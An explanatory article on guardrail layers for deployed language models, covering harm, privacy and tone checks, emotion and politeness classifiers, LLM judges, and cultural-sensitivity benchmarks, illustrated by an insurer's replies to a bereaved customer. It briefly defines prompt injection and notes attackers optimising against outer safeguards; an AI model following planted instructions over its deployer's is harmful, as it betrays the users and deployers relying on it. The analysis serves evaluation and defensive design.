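# Guardrail frameworks for language models: how tone, sensitivity and harm-prevention metrics fit together in deployment

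## What is a guardrail layer, and what does it check?

A guardrail layer is software that checks the text going into and coming out of a deployed language model. The deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, relies on the layer to stop abusive or dangerous replies, prevent leaks of personal data, resist users who try to talk the model out of its instructions, and sometimes keep replies polite and appropriate to the reader's culture. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, usually the model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk.

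Each check in the layer consists of a metric, a threshold t and an action. The metric gives a text x a score s(x). If s(x) > t, the check fails, and the software blocks the text, changes it or raises a flag. The metric is based on a policy, which is the deployer's written rule about what content is forbidden or required. An inline check runs before the user sees the reply. Offline evaluation scores stored or test replies afterwards, so it doesn't block anything, but its results can lead the deployer to change the system.

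### Inside the model and around it

Developers build safety into the model as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate the model's answers, and training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) to favour highly rated answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts such training as the first layer of defence and deployment guardrails as the second. It compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but a hazard has to pass through all of them. The comparison is a little optimistic, because layers work best together when they have different weaknesses, and the same report cites attacks that target each layer in turn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outer safeguards can prevent many unintentional harms but hold up less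 well against an attacker who has optimised against them.

Because the layer is separate software, it can work without the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers can run the checks on a text without calling a model, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The layer can also survive tampering with the model. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, removes controls inside the model, while controls on the platform that serves it can persist.

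A deployer can switch the outer layer off. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes doing this by setting the threshold to 1. Ansari surveys twenty controls on running models and finds that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but that readiness applies only when the deployer cooperates and users have low to medium capability. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public, has no outer layer unless they add one.

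Companies mix the two approaches. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes retraining the default model to recognise distress and rerouting some conversations to safer models. A business that rents a model usually has little say in its training, but it can set up the outer layer itself.

The oldest tool in that layer is the word list, which is still an option in current products. Toxicity classifiers came later. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 to score online comments by their perceived effect on a conversation, and at one point the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to SalesTechStar's *Google's Jigsaw Announces Toxicity-Reducing API Perspective*. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool. *Taxonomy-Adaptive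 Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such classifiers suited chatbots poorly because they had fixed labels and could not handle long, complex exchanges. Developers turned to programmable toolkits and guard models. In a toolkit such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, the deployer writes the limits of a conversation as code. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard are language models trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe under a policy.

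### One message through the layer

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant on its website. A woman writes that her husband died three weeks ago and asks whether his life insurance will pay off the mortgage. She adds that she sees no point in going on.

That last remark may be ordinary grief, or it may be a warning. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, a study of adolescents, classed agreement that life is not worth living as passive suicidal ideation, distinct from an active wish to die. *Death of a Close Relative and the Risk of Suicide in Sweden*, which examined 31,059 suicides, found that the association between bereavement and suicide was strongest among people aged 45 and older in the first month after a partner's death. This is a relative risk, and most widows are in no such danger, but an insurer's claims staff deal with people during that month.

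Human staff hear such remarks fairly often. One in four frontline staff receive at least one disclosure of suicide each year, according to Money Advice Trust's *Suicide First Aid Training*, though the figure appears on a page that promotes a training course. British guidance for these conversations is concrete. The Association of British Insurers' *Mental Health and Insurance Standards* (2026) commit members to training that helps front-line staff show compassion and use appropriate language. Money and Mental Health's *Banks' role in suicide prevention* calls for staff who can recognise indirect as well as explicit warning signs and who know where to escalate. The British government's *Debt management vulnerability toolkit for frontline debt management staff* includes the BLAKE protocol, a procedure for supporting a suicidal customer until a referral is possible. An assistant that takes over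 these conversations won't follow any of this guidance unless someone builds it in.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how one commercial product would handle the widow's message. The input checks run first, in parallel to save time. (Amazon calls its filters "policies", a narrower use of the word than the written rule.) If a check fails, the system returns a prewritten message and discards the model's work. If the message passes, the model drafts a reply and the output checks examine it. The system then sends the reply unchanged, masks the personal details in it, or substitutes a prewritten message. The deployer pays only for the input check if the prompt is blocked, but pays for both checks and the model's reply if the reply is blocked.

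A deployer can also set the layer to report what it finds without changing the text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes this detect mode, which lets the deployer look for mistakes before turning on blocking.

The log stores records that can later be used for offline evaluation. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears there in plain text if the customer has enabled logging. A filter could therefore keep the widow's words from the model, but anyone with access to the log could still read them.

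A check's results depend a good deal on how much text it reads. IBM's filter splits a text into sentences and reviews them one at a time. Amazon lets deployers limit a check to the user's input, excluding the conversation history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) argues for considering more of the conversation, because a request that looks ordinary can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. If the widow asks, five messages later, whether her own policy pays out whatever the cause of death, a check that reads only that message would score it as a routine insurance question.

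### Three families of checks

Suppose her first message passes the input checks. The model might draft any of these replies:

- "The policy covers the outstanding mortgage. Please upload the death certificate and the claim form. We pay within ten working days."
- "I am so sorry for your loss. Yes, the policy covers the mortgage, so that is one worry fewer. Take all the time you need with the forms, and we will look after the rest."
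- "I am so sorry about your husband. You said you see no point in going on, and I want to ask about that first: are you having thoughts of suicide? You can reach a crisis line right now, and I can ask a colleague to call you today. The policy does cover the mortgage, and the forms can wait."

The first is correct but brisk. The second is warm but overlooks the risk. The third is warm and points to help, and comes closest to following the guidance for human staff.

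Communication checks concern the manner of a reply. *Tone & Sensitivity*, from Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, describes two of them. The tone metric checks whether a reply has the right emotional or professional register for its context, and the cultural sensitivity metric checks whether it is respectful, inclusive and free of culturally inappropriate language. The company says these metrics foster trust, inclusivity and harm prevention, but gives no measurements to support this. A tone check whose rubric requires empathy would probably fail the brisk draft and pass the other two.

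Harm checks look for dangerous or abusive content, including toxicity, hate, violence and encouragement of self-harm. Vendors use different categories. Amazon's content filter has six: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the prompt. None is named self-harm. IBM's basic filter covers hate speech, abusive language and profanity. None of the widow's three drafts contains harmful content of any of these kinds, but a crude word list that included "suicide" would block the third draft and let the other two through.

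Privacy checks look for personal data, and security checks look for attempts to manipulate the model. Some use fixed patterns, which work well enough for card numbers and email addresses, while others use a trained model that considers the surrounding text. Security checks mainly target prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text, hoping the model will follow them instead of the deployer's. The insurer needs both privacy and security checks because its assistant handles policy records and anyone on the internet can write to it.

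Products also offer checks outside these families, such as whether a reply agrees with the source documents or whether output is valid code. The boundaries between the families are also not sharp. *Built-in evals*, Future AGI's catalogue of ready-made metrics, lists cultural sensitivity under safety, among things that "must never reach your user", and tone under output quality, alongside tests of brevity and formatting. Fourteen of the fifteen safety metrics use an LLM judge, a general language model working from a rubric.

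The same catalogue lists the inputs that each metric requires. The metrics for tone, toxicity, cultural sensitivity, harmful advice and clinically inappropriate tone require only the output. Read alone, the second draft is a kind and accurate letter about a mortgage. Its fault is an omission that a reader can notice only by also reading the widow's message. The draft could therefore pass all of these checks and still answer a possibly suicidal customer with a note about forms.

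### What "sensitivity" means

Product documents use "sensitivity" for quite different things. In Future AGI's metric it means respect for the cultures and identities of readers. In IBM's manual, "filter sensitivity" means strictness, that is, how low a score is enough to set off the filter. Amazon's "sensitive information" is personal data, and OpenAI's "sensitive conversations" are those about suicide, psychosis and similar subjects, so in both of these the adjective describes the topic or the data. (Statisticians have a further use: for them, sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches.)

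The two meanings of "sensitivity" can lead a team to make the wrong change. A manager who asks for "more sensitivity" after a complaint from a bereaved customer presumably wants gentler wording. An engineer could reasonably take the request to mean lowering the blocking threshold, and the assistant would then block more messages from bereaved customers.

### Counting the mistakes

A filter's threshold affects how much harmful content it misses and how much harmless text it flags. IBM's scores run from 0 to 1, and in its manual IBM describes a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 as safer because the filter catches more harmful content, though it also flags more harmless text. At 0.8 or 0.9, the filter misses more harmful content, but what it flags is more likely to be harmful.

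If 50 of 10,000 replies are harmful, a check that catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would miss 5 harmful replies and flag 199 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The miss rate, the share of harmful replies that get through, is 5 of 50, or 10%. Recall, the share of harmful replies that the check catches, is the other 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable replies that the check flags, is 199 of 9,950, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is only 45 of 244, or about 18%, because acceptable replies outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. For half the flagged replies to be harmful at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

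Accuracy alone doesn't show this. The check is right about 98% of the time, but a check that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time. Evaluators therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. This check's F1 is 0.31.

AUC, the area under the curve, summarizes how well a metric separates harmful replies from acceptable ones across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Drawing the curve as straight lines through the one point known for this check gives an AUC of 0.94. If harmful replies became ten times rarer, the AUC would stay the same but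 precision would fall sharply, so a high AUC in a vendor's brochure is a poor guide to what share of alarms will be false.

Precision is lower for messages like the widow's. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The rate may well differ for an insurer's customers, but at 0.05%, a million messages would include 500 with such signs. A check with the same error rates would find 450 of them and raise 19,990 false alarms, for a precision of about 2%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Whether 19,990 false alarms are tolerable depends mostly on how the system responds to them. Adding a sentence that mentions a helpline barely inconveniences those customers, but blocking the conversation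 denies them the answer they came for.

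## How is tone measured?

To count a check's mistakes, someone has to know which replies are bad. A leaked card number is easy to recognize, but tone is often hard to judge because people who read the same sentence disagree about whether it is sad, polite or kind. Any metric trained or tested on their labels reflects that disagreement.

### Describing a tone and judging it

A tone metric can measure either the tone of a reply (sad, formal, polite) or whether that tone fits the occasion. The insurer's brisk draft to the widow, with its "Please upload the death certificate and the claim form", is formal and neutral whoever reads it. It would suit a solicitor handling the estate but would probably seem cold to the widow.

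A check that is given only the reply can't measure whether the tone fits the situation, or detect that the warm draft ignored the widow's remark. The solicitor and the widow receive the same text, so both copies get the same score, and the check is wrong about one of them wherever the deployer sets the threshold. A stronger model doesn't fix this, because its input still lacks the necessary information. A reply-only check can still catch language that would be wrong on almost any occasion, such as an insult.

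Future AGI's *Tone, Toxicity & Bias Evals* describes a tone metric that returns emotion labels and a politeness check that receives only the reply and returns a pass or a fail with a reason. In the tutorial's example of a failure, the reply is "That's not my problem. Read the FAQ." and the sample reason is that it "does not address the customer's concern". The verdict is right, since the reply would be rude to anyone, but the reason refers to a concern that was never part of the check's input.

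### Emotion classifiers

An emotion classifier assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed list. To build one, developers collect texts, pay people to label the emotions in each, and train a language model to reproduce those labels. The trained model typically scores each emotion from 0 to 1, and the software reports the emotions that score above a cutoff.

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias et al., 2020) is a common source of training data. It contains 58,009 short English comments from Reddit. The raters, native English speakers from India, chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". They saw each comment on its own, without its author or the forum it came from. Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no emotion label in common.

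In GoEmotions, at least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but at least three did so on only 31%. Some matches happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of items on which two raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In GoEmotions, kappa varies widely between emotions, as does the F1 of the classifier that Demszky and colleagues trained on the labels.

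| Emotion | Kappa between raters | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.749 | 0.86 |
| Sadness | 0.336 | 0.49 |
| Caring | 0.252 | 0.39 |
| Annoyance | 0.192 | 0.34 |
| Grief | 0.095 | 0.00 |

The classifier averaged 0.46 over all the labels. It did best on emotions that particular words signal, as "thanks" does for gratitude. Grief was rare in the data (admiration was 30 times as common), and the classifier never identified it correctly, tending to confuse it with sadness. That gap would be especially serious for a life insurer, which deals with bereaved customers. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped every label that only one rater chose. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports about 0.55 for later models, and cites an analysis in which more labels fitted these comments when the context was missing.

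Readers who agree with each other may still misread the writer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had outside readers and five language models label the same posts. Kappa against the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Neither the models nor the readers did well. The models reached an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for other readers. An insurer that sorts incoming messages by emotion may therefore misread the widow's message before it drafts a reply.

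A high score against a dataset's labels can be fairly weak evidence that a model understands emotion. *HUME* (2025), which compares people with models that turn text into numbers for sorting and search, includes a small emotion task. Two annotators agreed on 52% of its 48 items, a kappa of 0.39. Against the dataset's own labels, people scored 46% and the best model scored 87%. The model probably scored higher because it had picked up how the original labellers used the labels, not because it understands emotion twice as well as people do.

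### Splunk's two scores

Splunk's *Tone* documents an emotion classifier sold as part of a monitoring product. It takes in text and sorts replies into nine categories: neutral, joy, love, fear, surprise, sadness, anger, annoyance and confusion. A small language model does the sorting, and Splunk puts its accuracy at 80% on the GoEmotions validation set. (Galileo, another vendor, lists the same nine labels and the same figure for its own metric, so the two may well be one classifier.)

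Splunk also reports results for general models prompted to do the same job, this time against expert labels on an internal dataset. The measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label with equal weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.94, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview both scored 0.97.

Splunk gives no model a score on both datasets, so a buyer can't conclude from its figures that a prompted model beats the small one by up to 17 points.

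Accuracy and macro F1 can also differ widely when some labels are much more common than others. If 90 of 100 replies are neutral and 10 are sad, a classifier that labels everything neutral has an accuracy of 90% but a macro F1 of only 0.47. The choice of measure hardly matters on Splunk's internal set, where GPT-4.1 scores 0.98 on both, because each label has a similar number of texts, between 50 and 89.

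The difference between the datasets matters more. GoEmotions consists of Reddit comments whose raters often disagreed. The internal set behind GPT-4.1's result has 565 texts in eight categories. The missing category is annoyance, which is close to anger and which the GoEmotions raters could barely agree on. Splunk also doesn't explain how it fitted 28 GoEmotions labels into nine. Scores as high as 0.97 suggest that the internal texts are fairly clear-cut. To compare the models, a deployer would need to run them all on the same texts, preferably its own replies, labeled by its own staff.

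Even perfectly accurate labels would not be enough for the insurer to judge whether a reply has the right tone. None of the nine labels is compassion, and the list doesn't include GoEmotions' "caring". The reply that asks the widow about suicidal thoughts could plausibly be labelled love, sadness, fear or neutral. Splunk advises deployers to set appropriate tones for different contexts, which leaves them to decide what is appropriate. Someone at the insurer has to write a rule such as "no joy in replies about a death", and the software has to detect that the message is about a death.

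### Politeness and formality classifiers

A politeness classifier assigns a text a class or a score. Computational work on politeness goes back to Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. They collected requests that users of Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had made to each other. Five annotators in the United States rated each of almost 11,000 requests on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. The researchers put the annotators' ratings on a common scale and averaged them for each request.

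Their program then searches a request for markers of politeness, such as thanks, apologies and hedges. The classifier combines these markers with the request's individual words, using weights learned from the ratings. Requests with "could you" or "would you" scored well above those with "can you" or "will you". Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence scored higher than average (0.49, where the average request is 0), but those with "please" at the start of a sentence scored lower (−0.30), presumably because a command usually follows. The insurer's "Please upload the death certificate" also puts "please" at the start.

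The annotators agreed much more often about very polite and very impolite requests than about those in between. On the Wikipedia requests, all five chose the same side of the slider for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. The researchers therefore trained and tested the classifier only on the outer quarters. Its accuracy on Wikipedia was 83.8%, close to the 86.7% achieved by a new group of annotators. When the researchers applied the Wikipedia classifier to Stack Exchange, its accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 80.9% for people. A company's assistant is seldom openly rude, so most of its replies probably fall in the middle range, where people disagree and the researchers did not test the classifier.

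Formality classifiers work in much the same way and return "formal" or "informal", but their accuracy varies widely. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) compares three on English sentences whose formality annotators had agreed on. A classifier built for one language got 91% right, GPT-4o with a written definition of formality got 98%, and a multilingual classifier got 17.5%. The multilingual classifier must have labelled every sentence formal, because it got all the formal ones right and all the informal ones wrong.

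If a deployer with customers in several languages translates replies into English to score them, the translation can change the tone before it is measured. *XFORMAL* (2021), a benchmark for formality in several languages, includes English sentences that were machine-translated into another language and back. Formal sentences stayed formal, but informal ones became more formal. A reply that is too chatty for a bereaved customer might therefore pass after translation.

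### LLM judges with a rubric

To measure tone with an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt containing a rubric that defines each score. Software adds the reply and, if the developer wishes, the message it answers. The judge returns a score, often with a reason. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of medical explanations, the judges read the prompt and response together and rate emotional empathy from 1 to 3, with a definition for each level. A second rubric covers cognitive empathy, roughly the understanding of another person's situation.

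Learning Commons, which publishes automated evaluators for education, has a more demanding rubric for teachers' feedback. Feedback should be neutral and professional, not harsh or dismissive, and should address the work rather than judge the student as a person. Praise should match the quality of the work, so inflated praise counts against the feedback. The evaluator requires the student's text as well as the feedback, because "a superb essay" may be true of one essay and misleading about another. Quill.org and Leanlab Education developed the underlying rubric with Anastasiya Lipnevich.

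A check that rewarded only warmth would favour inflated praise. The insurer faces a similar risk, because the most comforting thing an assistant can tell the widow is that the claim will succeed, even if no one has confirmed it. That reply would fail a rubric modelled on the one for teachers, provided the judge could also see the policy and the claim's status.

Learning Commons warns that communities may differ on what seems supportive or harsh, and that its labels reflect the judgement of a small set of annotators. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest on its test data, but the organisation chose GPT-5.4 to keep its evaluators consistent with each other. It says other configurations will give different results.

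Indirect criticism is a good test of how much context a judge needs. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) reviews models in which polite speech is a compromise between being accurate, making the listener feel good, and seeming both kind and honest. A listener who knows what the speaker really thinks can tell which of these aims the speaker favoured. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge that sorts remarks by politeness strategy, from blunt to indirect. Its kappa was 0.88 on 43 remarks from the paper's own experiment, all with labels that both researchers agreed on, but 0.59 on 135 remarks from Zhao and Hawkins's data. The judge found all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 indirect ones. It was given only the words, while the annotators also knew the speaker's true opinion and so could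 recognise "It was interesting" as a veiled criticism.

### Do judges agree with people?

LLM judges now come close to experts, on average, at rating empathy, the most studied aspect of tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared how three experts, a group of crowdworkers and several models rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Across 21 aspects of the replies, the median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the median rating is steadier than any one expert's. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less.

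The model was less reliable than the averages suggest at judging whether a supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Its agreement with the experts on this was 0.17, while pairs of experts reached between 0.35 and 0.51. Agreement between the model and the experts was much higher (0.86) on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which usually means asking a question. Poor detection of dismissiveness is a serious weakness in a tone check for bereaved customers, which exists largely to catch dismissive replies.

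Expert agreement may also be the wrong target. Some of the people who had received support rated it themselves, and the experts' ratings matched theirs poorly, with a median kappa of 0.11. Crowdworkers' ratings matched better, at 0.33, though Kumar and colleagues suspect this is because crowdworkers and recipients both rated generously. The insurer will probably have to ask widows how its replies feel to them.

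Where the threshold is set can also change how good a judge appears. On one seven-point question in the same study, the F1 between an expert and the crowdworkers ranged from 45 to 95 out of 100, depending only on where the researchers split the scale into two classes.

Calibration is a further problem for inline checks. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared four LLM judges with three experts trained in psychiatry. Each rated ten replies to each of 1,000 mental health conversations on a five-point scale. The researchers measured agreement with two versions of the intraclass correlation, one for whether the raters ranked the models alike and one for whether they also gave the same scores. On empathy, the judges agreed closely with the experts on ranking (0.84 to 0.91) but much less on scores (0.29 to 0.50), because they overrated the replies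 by 0.58 to 0.82 of a point. GPT-4o gave an average score of 4.78, compared with the experts' 3.96. If the pass mark were 4, GPT-4o would comfortably pass a typical reply that the experts would narrowly fail.

Subtracting the average inflation helps, but not enough for judging individual replies. GPT-4o's mean squared error on empathy was 1.39, which leaves a typical error of about 0.85 points after the correction. The good ranking figures come from averages over 1,000 conversations. They support using a judge in offline evaluation to check whether a new version of the assistant is more empathetic than the old one, but give much less support for using it to block a particular reply. On safety, even the rankings were unreliable, at 0.26 to 0.69.

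Later and non-English studies have mixed results. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports agreement of 0.60 to 0.75 between the model and people on four aspects of empathy. Agreement was lowest on the two aspects where people also agreed least with each other. The study notes that measures meant to inform clinical decisions conventionally need more than 0.75.

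For Japanese medical dialogues, *EmplifAI* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge's scores tracked crowdworkers' scores for most of the models tested, but not for the GPT model, whose dialogues the judge rated at almost exactly 5 on every criterion. A judge whose scores barely vary is of little use for finding a good model's weaker replies. *SPLIT* (2026), which covers English and Ukrainian, finds only weak agreement on empathy between people and a jury of models. It suggests that the jury may respond more to emotionally appropriate vocabulary than to anything deeper.

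Many of the judges in these studies are models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well do better, but they won't resolve the cases where experts disagree.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose the widow phones instead. Many voice assistants turn her speech into text, pass the text to a language model, and turn the model's reply back into speech. According to *TASTE2* (2026), only text passes between the stages, so emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) can't influence the language model. "I'm fine, I just need the form" produces the same text whether she says it briskly or through tears. Sarcasm can be lost in the same way.

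Developers can restore some of the vocal tone that a transcript loses. The system in *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) works on recordings from a crisis hotline. One model transcribes the call, and another detects signs such as sobbing, sighing or a trembling voice and describes them in words. The software adds these descriptions to the transcript, and a language model then rates how serious the crisis is.

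Models that accept audio directly still rely heavily on the words. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, gave audio models recordings with text that contradicted the voice, such as cheerful text with an angry voice. On average, the models followed the text 78% of the time. The researchers created these conflicts deliberately, so the figure isn't an error rate for ordinary calls. In the one model they examined internally, they could recover the speaker's gender perfectly from its internal signals, so the model had the information but didn't use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar gap between retaining acoustic cues and using them. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, found that six models tended to label speech "neutral" whenever the words were neutral, regardless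 of the voice.

The assistant's own voice raises the same difficulty. A check run on the text of a reply before it is converted to speech can't assess how it will sound. The question "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" could pass every text check and still be spoken to the widow in the cheerful voice the insurer chose for selling policies.

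## How is cultural sensitivity measured?

The simplest cultural sensitivity check is an LLM judge that reads only the reply and returns pass or fail with a reason. Future AGI's *Cultural Sensitivity* recommends such a check for content that reaches several cultures or regions, but the check has no input field for the reader's culture or the norms to apply.

Suppose the insurer's warm draft also told the widow that her husband is with God. That might comfort a devout widow but irritate an atheist. Like a reply-only tone check, the judge can't distinguish between the two readers, so its score depends on norms learned in training. Nobody at the insurer chose those norms or can look them up.

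Neighbouring countries can also follow the same custom differently. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Songkran, the New Year festival. The Buddhist bathing ritual comes at the start of the festival in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so a greeting written for one country is wrong for the other.

### Whose judgement does the judge match?

Developers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. *Jury Duty* (2026) objects that an agreement score doesn't specify which people, so a judge can look neutral while favouring one culture.

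The choice of raters strongly affects the scores. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities and five LLM judges scored AI-generated stories for cultural fit. The judges' scores correlated strongly with the community's average for the Luo (0.82 to 0.89) and fairly strongly for the Hausa (0.67 to 0.80). For the AmaXhosa, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The judges scored Xichangana stories in the 60s, while the community's average was 24.5. Two judges scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points lower than the community did. A deployer therefore couldn't correct the judges' scores by subtracting the same number from all of them.

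Fluency doesn't guarantee cultural knowledge either. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) treats the two as separate skills and cites evidence that LLM judges agree less with people when a response depends on cultural details.

Judges do better when they have a written norm to apply. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges and three human annotators decided whether responses followed a documented norm. Each judge agreed with the human labels about 86% of the time, a kappa of 0.72 or 0.73. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. The annotators accepted 59% of the responses and the judges about 49%. An inline check built this way would probably block some replies that readers would have accepted.

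*CURE* (2025) also gave its judge and its annotators the same rubrics, and their scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.81. The scores diverged sharply on 78 of 400 responses. Of those 78, 38% involved distinctions between subgroups of a culture and 32% involved conflicting norms.

### A test written in Southeast Asia

Guard models, which many deployers use for harm checks, have the same problem with unstated norms. Most tests of them are in English or use machine translations from English, so they contain few local taboos. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, built a test for Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. It has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 replies in English and seven local languages. (Tamil, a minority language there, stands for Singapore.)

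The benchmark has three parts:

- **General harms.** The researchers took 600 prompts with replies from three English safety tests, translated them by machine, and had native speakers rewrite the translations to sound natural.
- **Cultural topics with clear intent.** Native speakers proposed 1,338 topics, such as festivals, foods and public figures. For these topics they wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one safe and one harmful, in English and their own language.
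- **Norm-dependent content.** The researchers listed things one should not do in each country. Templates turned each item into requests to encourage the act, explain how to do it, or present it as proper. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and four annotators labelled each prompt and reply.

Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models and four commercial filtering services. They report AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall across thresholds, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Unlike AUC, AUPRC depends on how common harmful texts are, so a model that guesses at random scores about the percentage of texts that are harmful. The table gives this random-guess score and the average score of all 24 systems for classifying prompts.

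| Part of the benchmark | Guessing | English | Local languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harms | 58 | 88 | 82 |
| Cultural topics, clear intent | 50 | 95 | 88 |
| Norm-dependent content | 22 | 52 | 46 |

The systems handled local names and festivals well when the intent was plain. Norm-dependent prompts were much harder, though the 36-point drop from general harms exaggerates the difference, because the score expected from guessing also drops by 36 points. Rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, the English averages are 0.71, 0.89 and 0.38, the last being for norm-dependent prompts. The systems also scored about six points lower in local languages, part of a wider pattern of unequal error rates.

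Llama 3.3 70B scored highest in English on the hardest part, at 67.9, ahead of the specialised products. It is a general model that was given a list of harm categories. The four commercial services scored between 30.0 and 45.5.

The errors went in both directions. Llama Guard 3 passed a request for ways to violate Myanmar's traditions of giving alms. It flagged a request for a newsletter telling people they may touch monks without asking, which the annotators considered fine.

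Some of the annotators' labels are open to dispute. For example, they marked as harmful a request for a blog post arguing that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism, and another to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy. Their instructions required texts to suit the country's traditions and regulations, but a deployer that values open debate might well allow both requests, as Llama Guard did. The annotators were also all students at a top university, so they are a narrow sample even of local opinion. A high score therefore means that a model's labels match those of this group under this policy.

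### The "sensitive" label

Thai annotators disagreed on whether to label criticism of the royal family safe or unsafe. According to Tasawong and colleagues, insulting the royal family has legal consequences, but criticising it is not illegal, though some people consider it inappropriate.

The researchers added a third label, "sensitive", for texts that might upset or divide people without being clearly harmful. The guidelines give the example of a request for help with a letter to the King that criticises the Thai government. A text gets this label if most annotators choose it, or if no label wins a majority. The label therefore covers texts that everyone finds sensitive as well as texts that half the annotators find harmless and half find harmful. Careful wording may be enough when annotators agree that a text is sensitive, but when they are split, someone has to decide whose view prevails.

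Over half of the norm-dependent prompts (1,576 of 3,010) are labelled "sensitive". Existing guard models return only "safe" or "harmful", so the researchers had to convert the "sensitive" label into one of those two. They count a sensitive prompt as safe, because the model can still answer it with care, and a sensitive reply as harmful, because risky material may reach the user. To score well, a guard model has to allow a Thai user's request for the letter to the King but block the letter itself if annotators would call it sensitive. This scoring is cautious, but it also rewards blocking legal criticism.

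Tasawong and colleagues also report scores without the sensitive cases. For Llama Guard 3 in English, the change is large (guessing scores in brackets).

| | Sensitive cases included | Sensitive cases left out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 56.7 (22) | 89.9 (47) |
| Replies | 67.1 (39) | 57.6 (9) |

The score for prompts rises by 33 points, partly because the guessing score is higher and partly because the model no longer loses points for rating sensitive prompts as dangerous. The score for replies falls, mainly because few harmful replies remain. Of the 1,156 replies that the benchmark counts as harmful, 984 are only sensitive, and Myanmar has just four clearly harmful replies in English. On the rescaled measure, the score for replies rises slightly without the sensitive cases, from 0.47 to 0.54.

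The same counting rule explains one of the paper's most alarming results, that Llama Guard 3 misclassified over 99% of the pairs in which a safe prompt received a harmful reply. By the researchers' counts, 830 of the 866 such pairs in the benchmark are a sensitive prompt with a sensitive reply. To classify one of these correctly, the model must mark the prompt as safe and the reply as harmful, even though people labelled both as sensitive.

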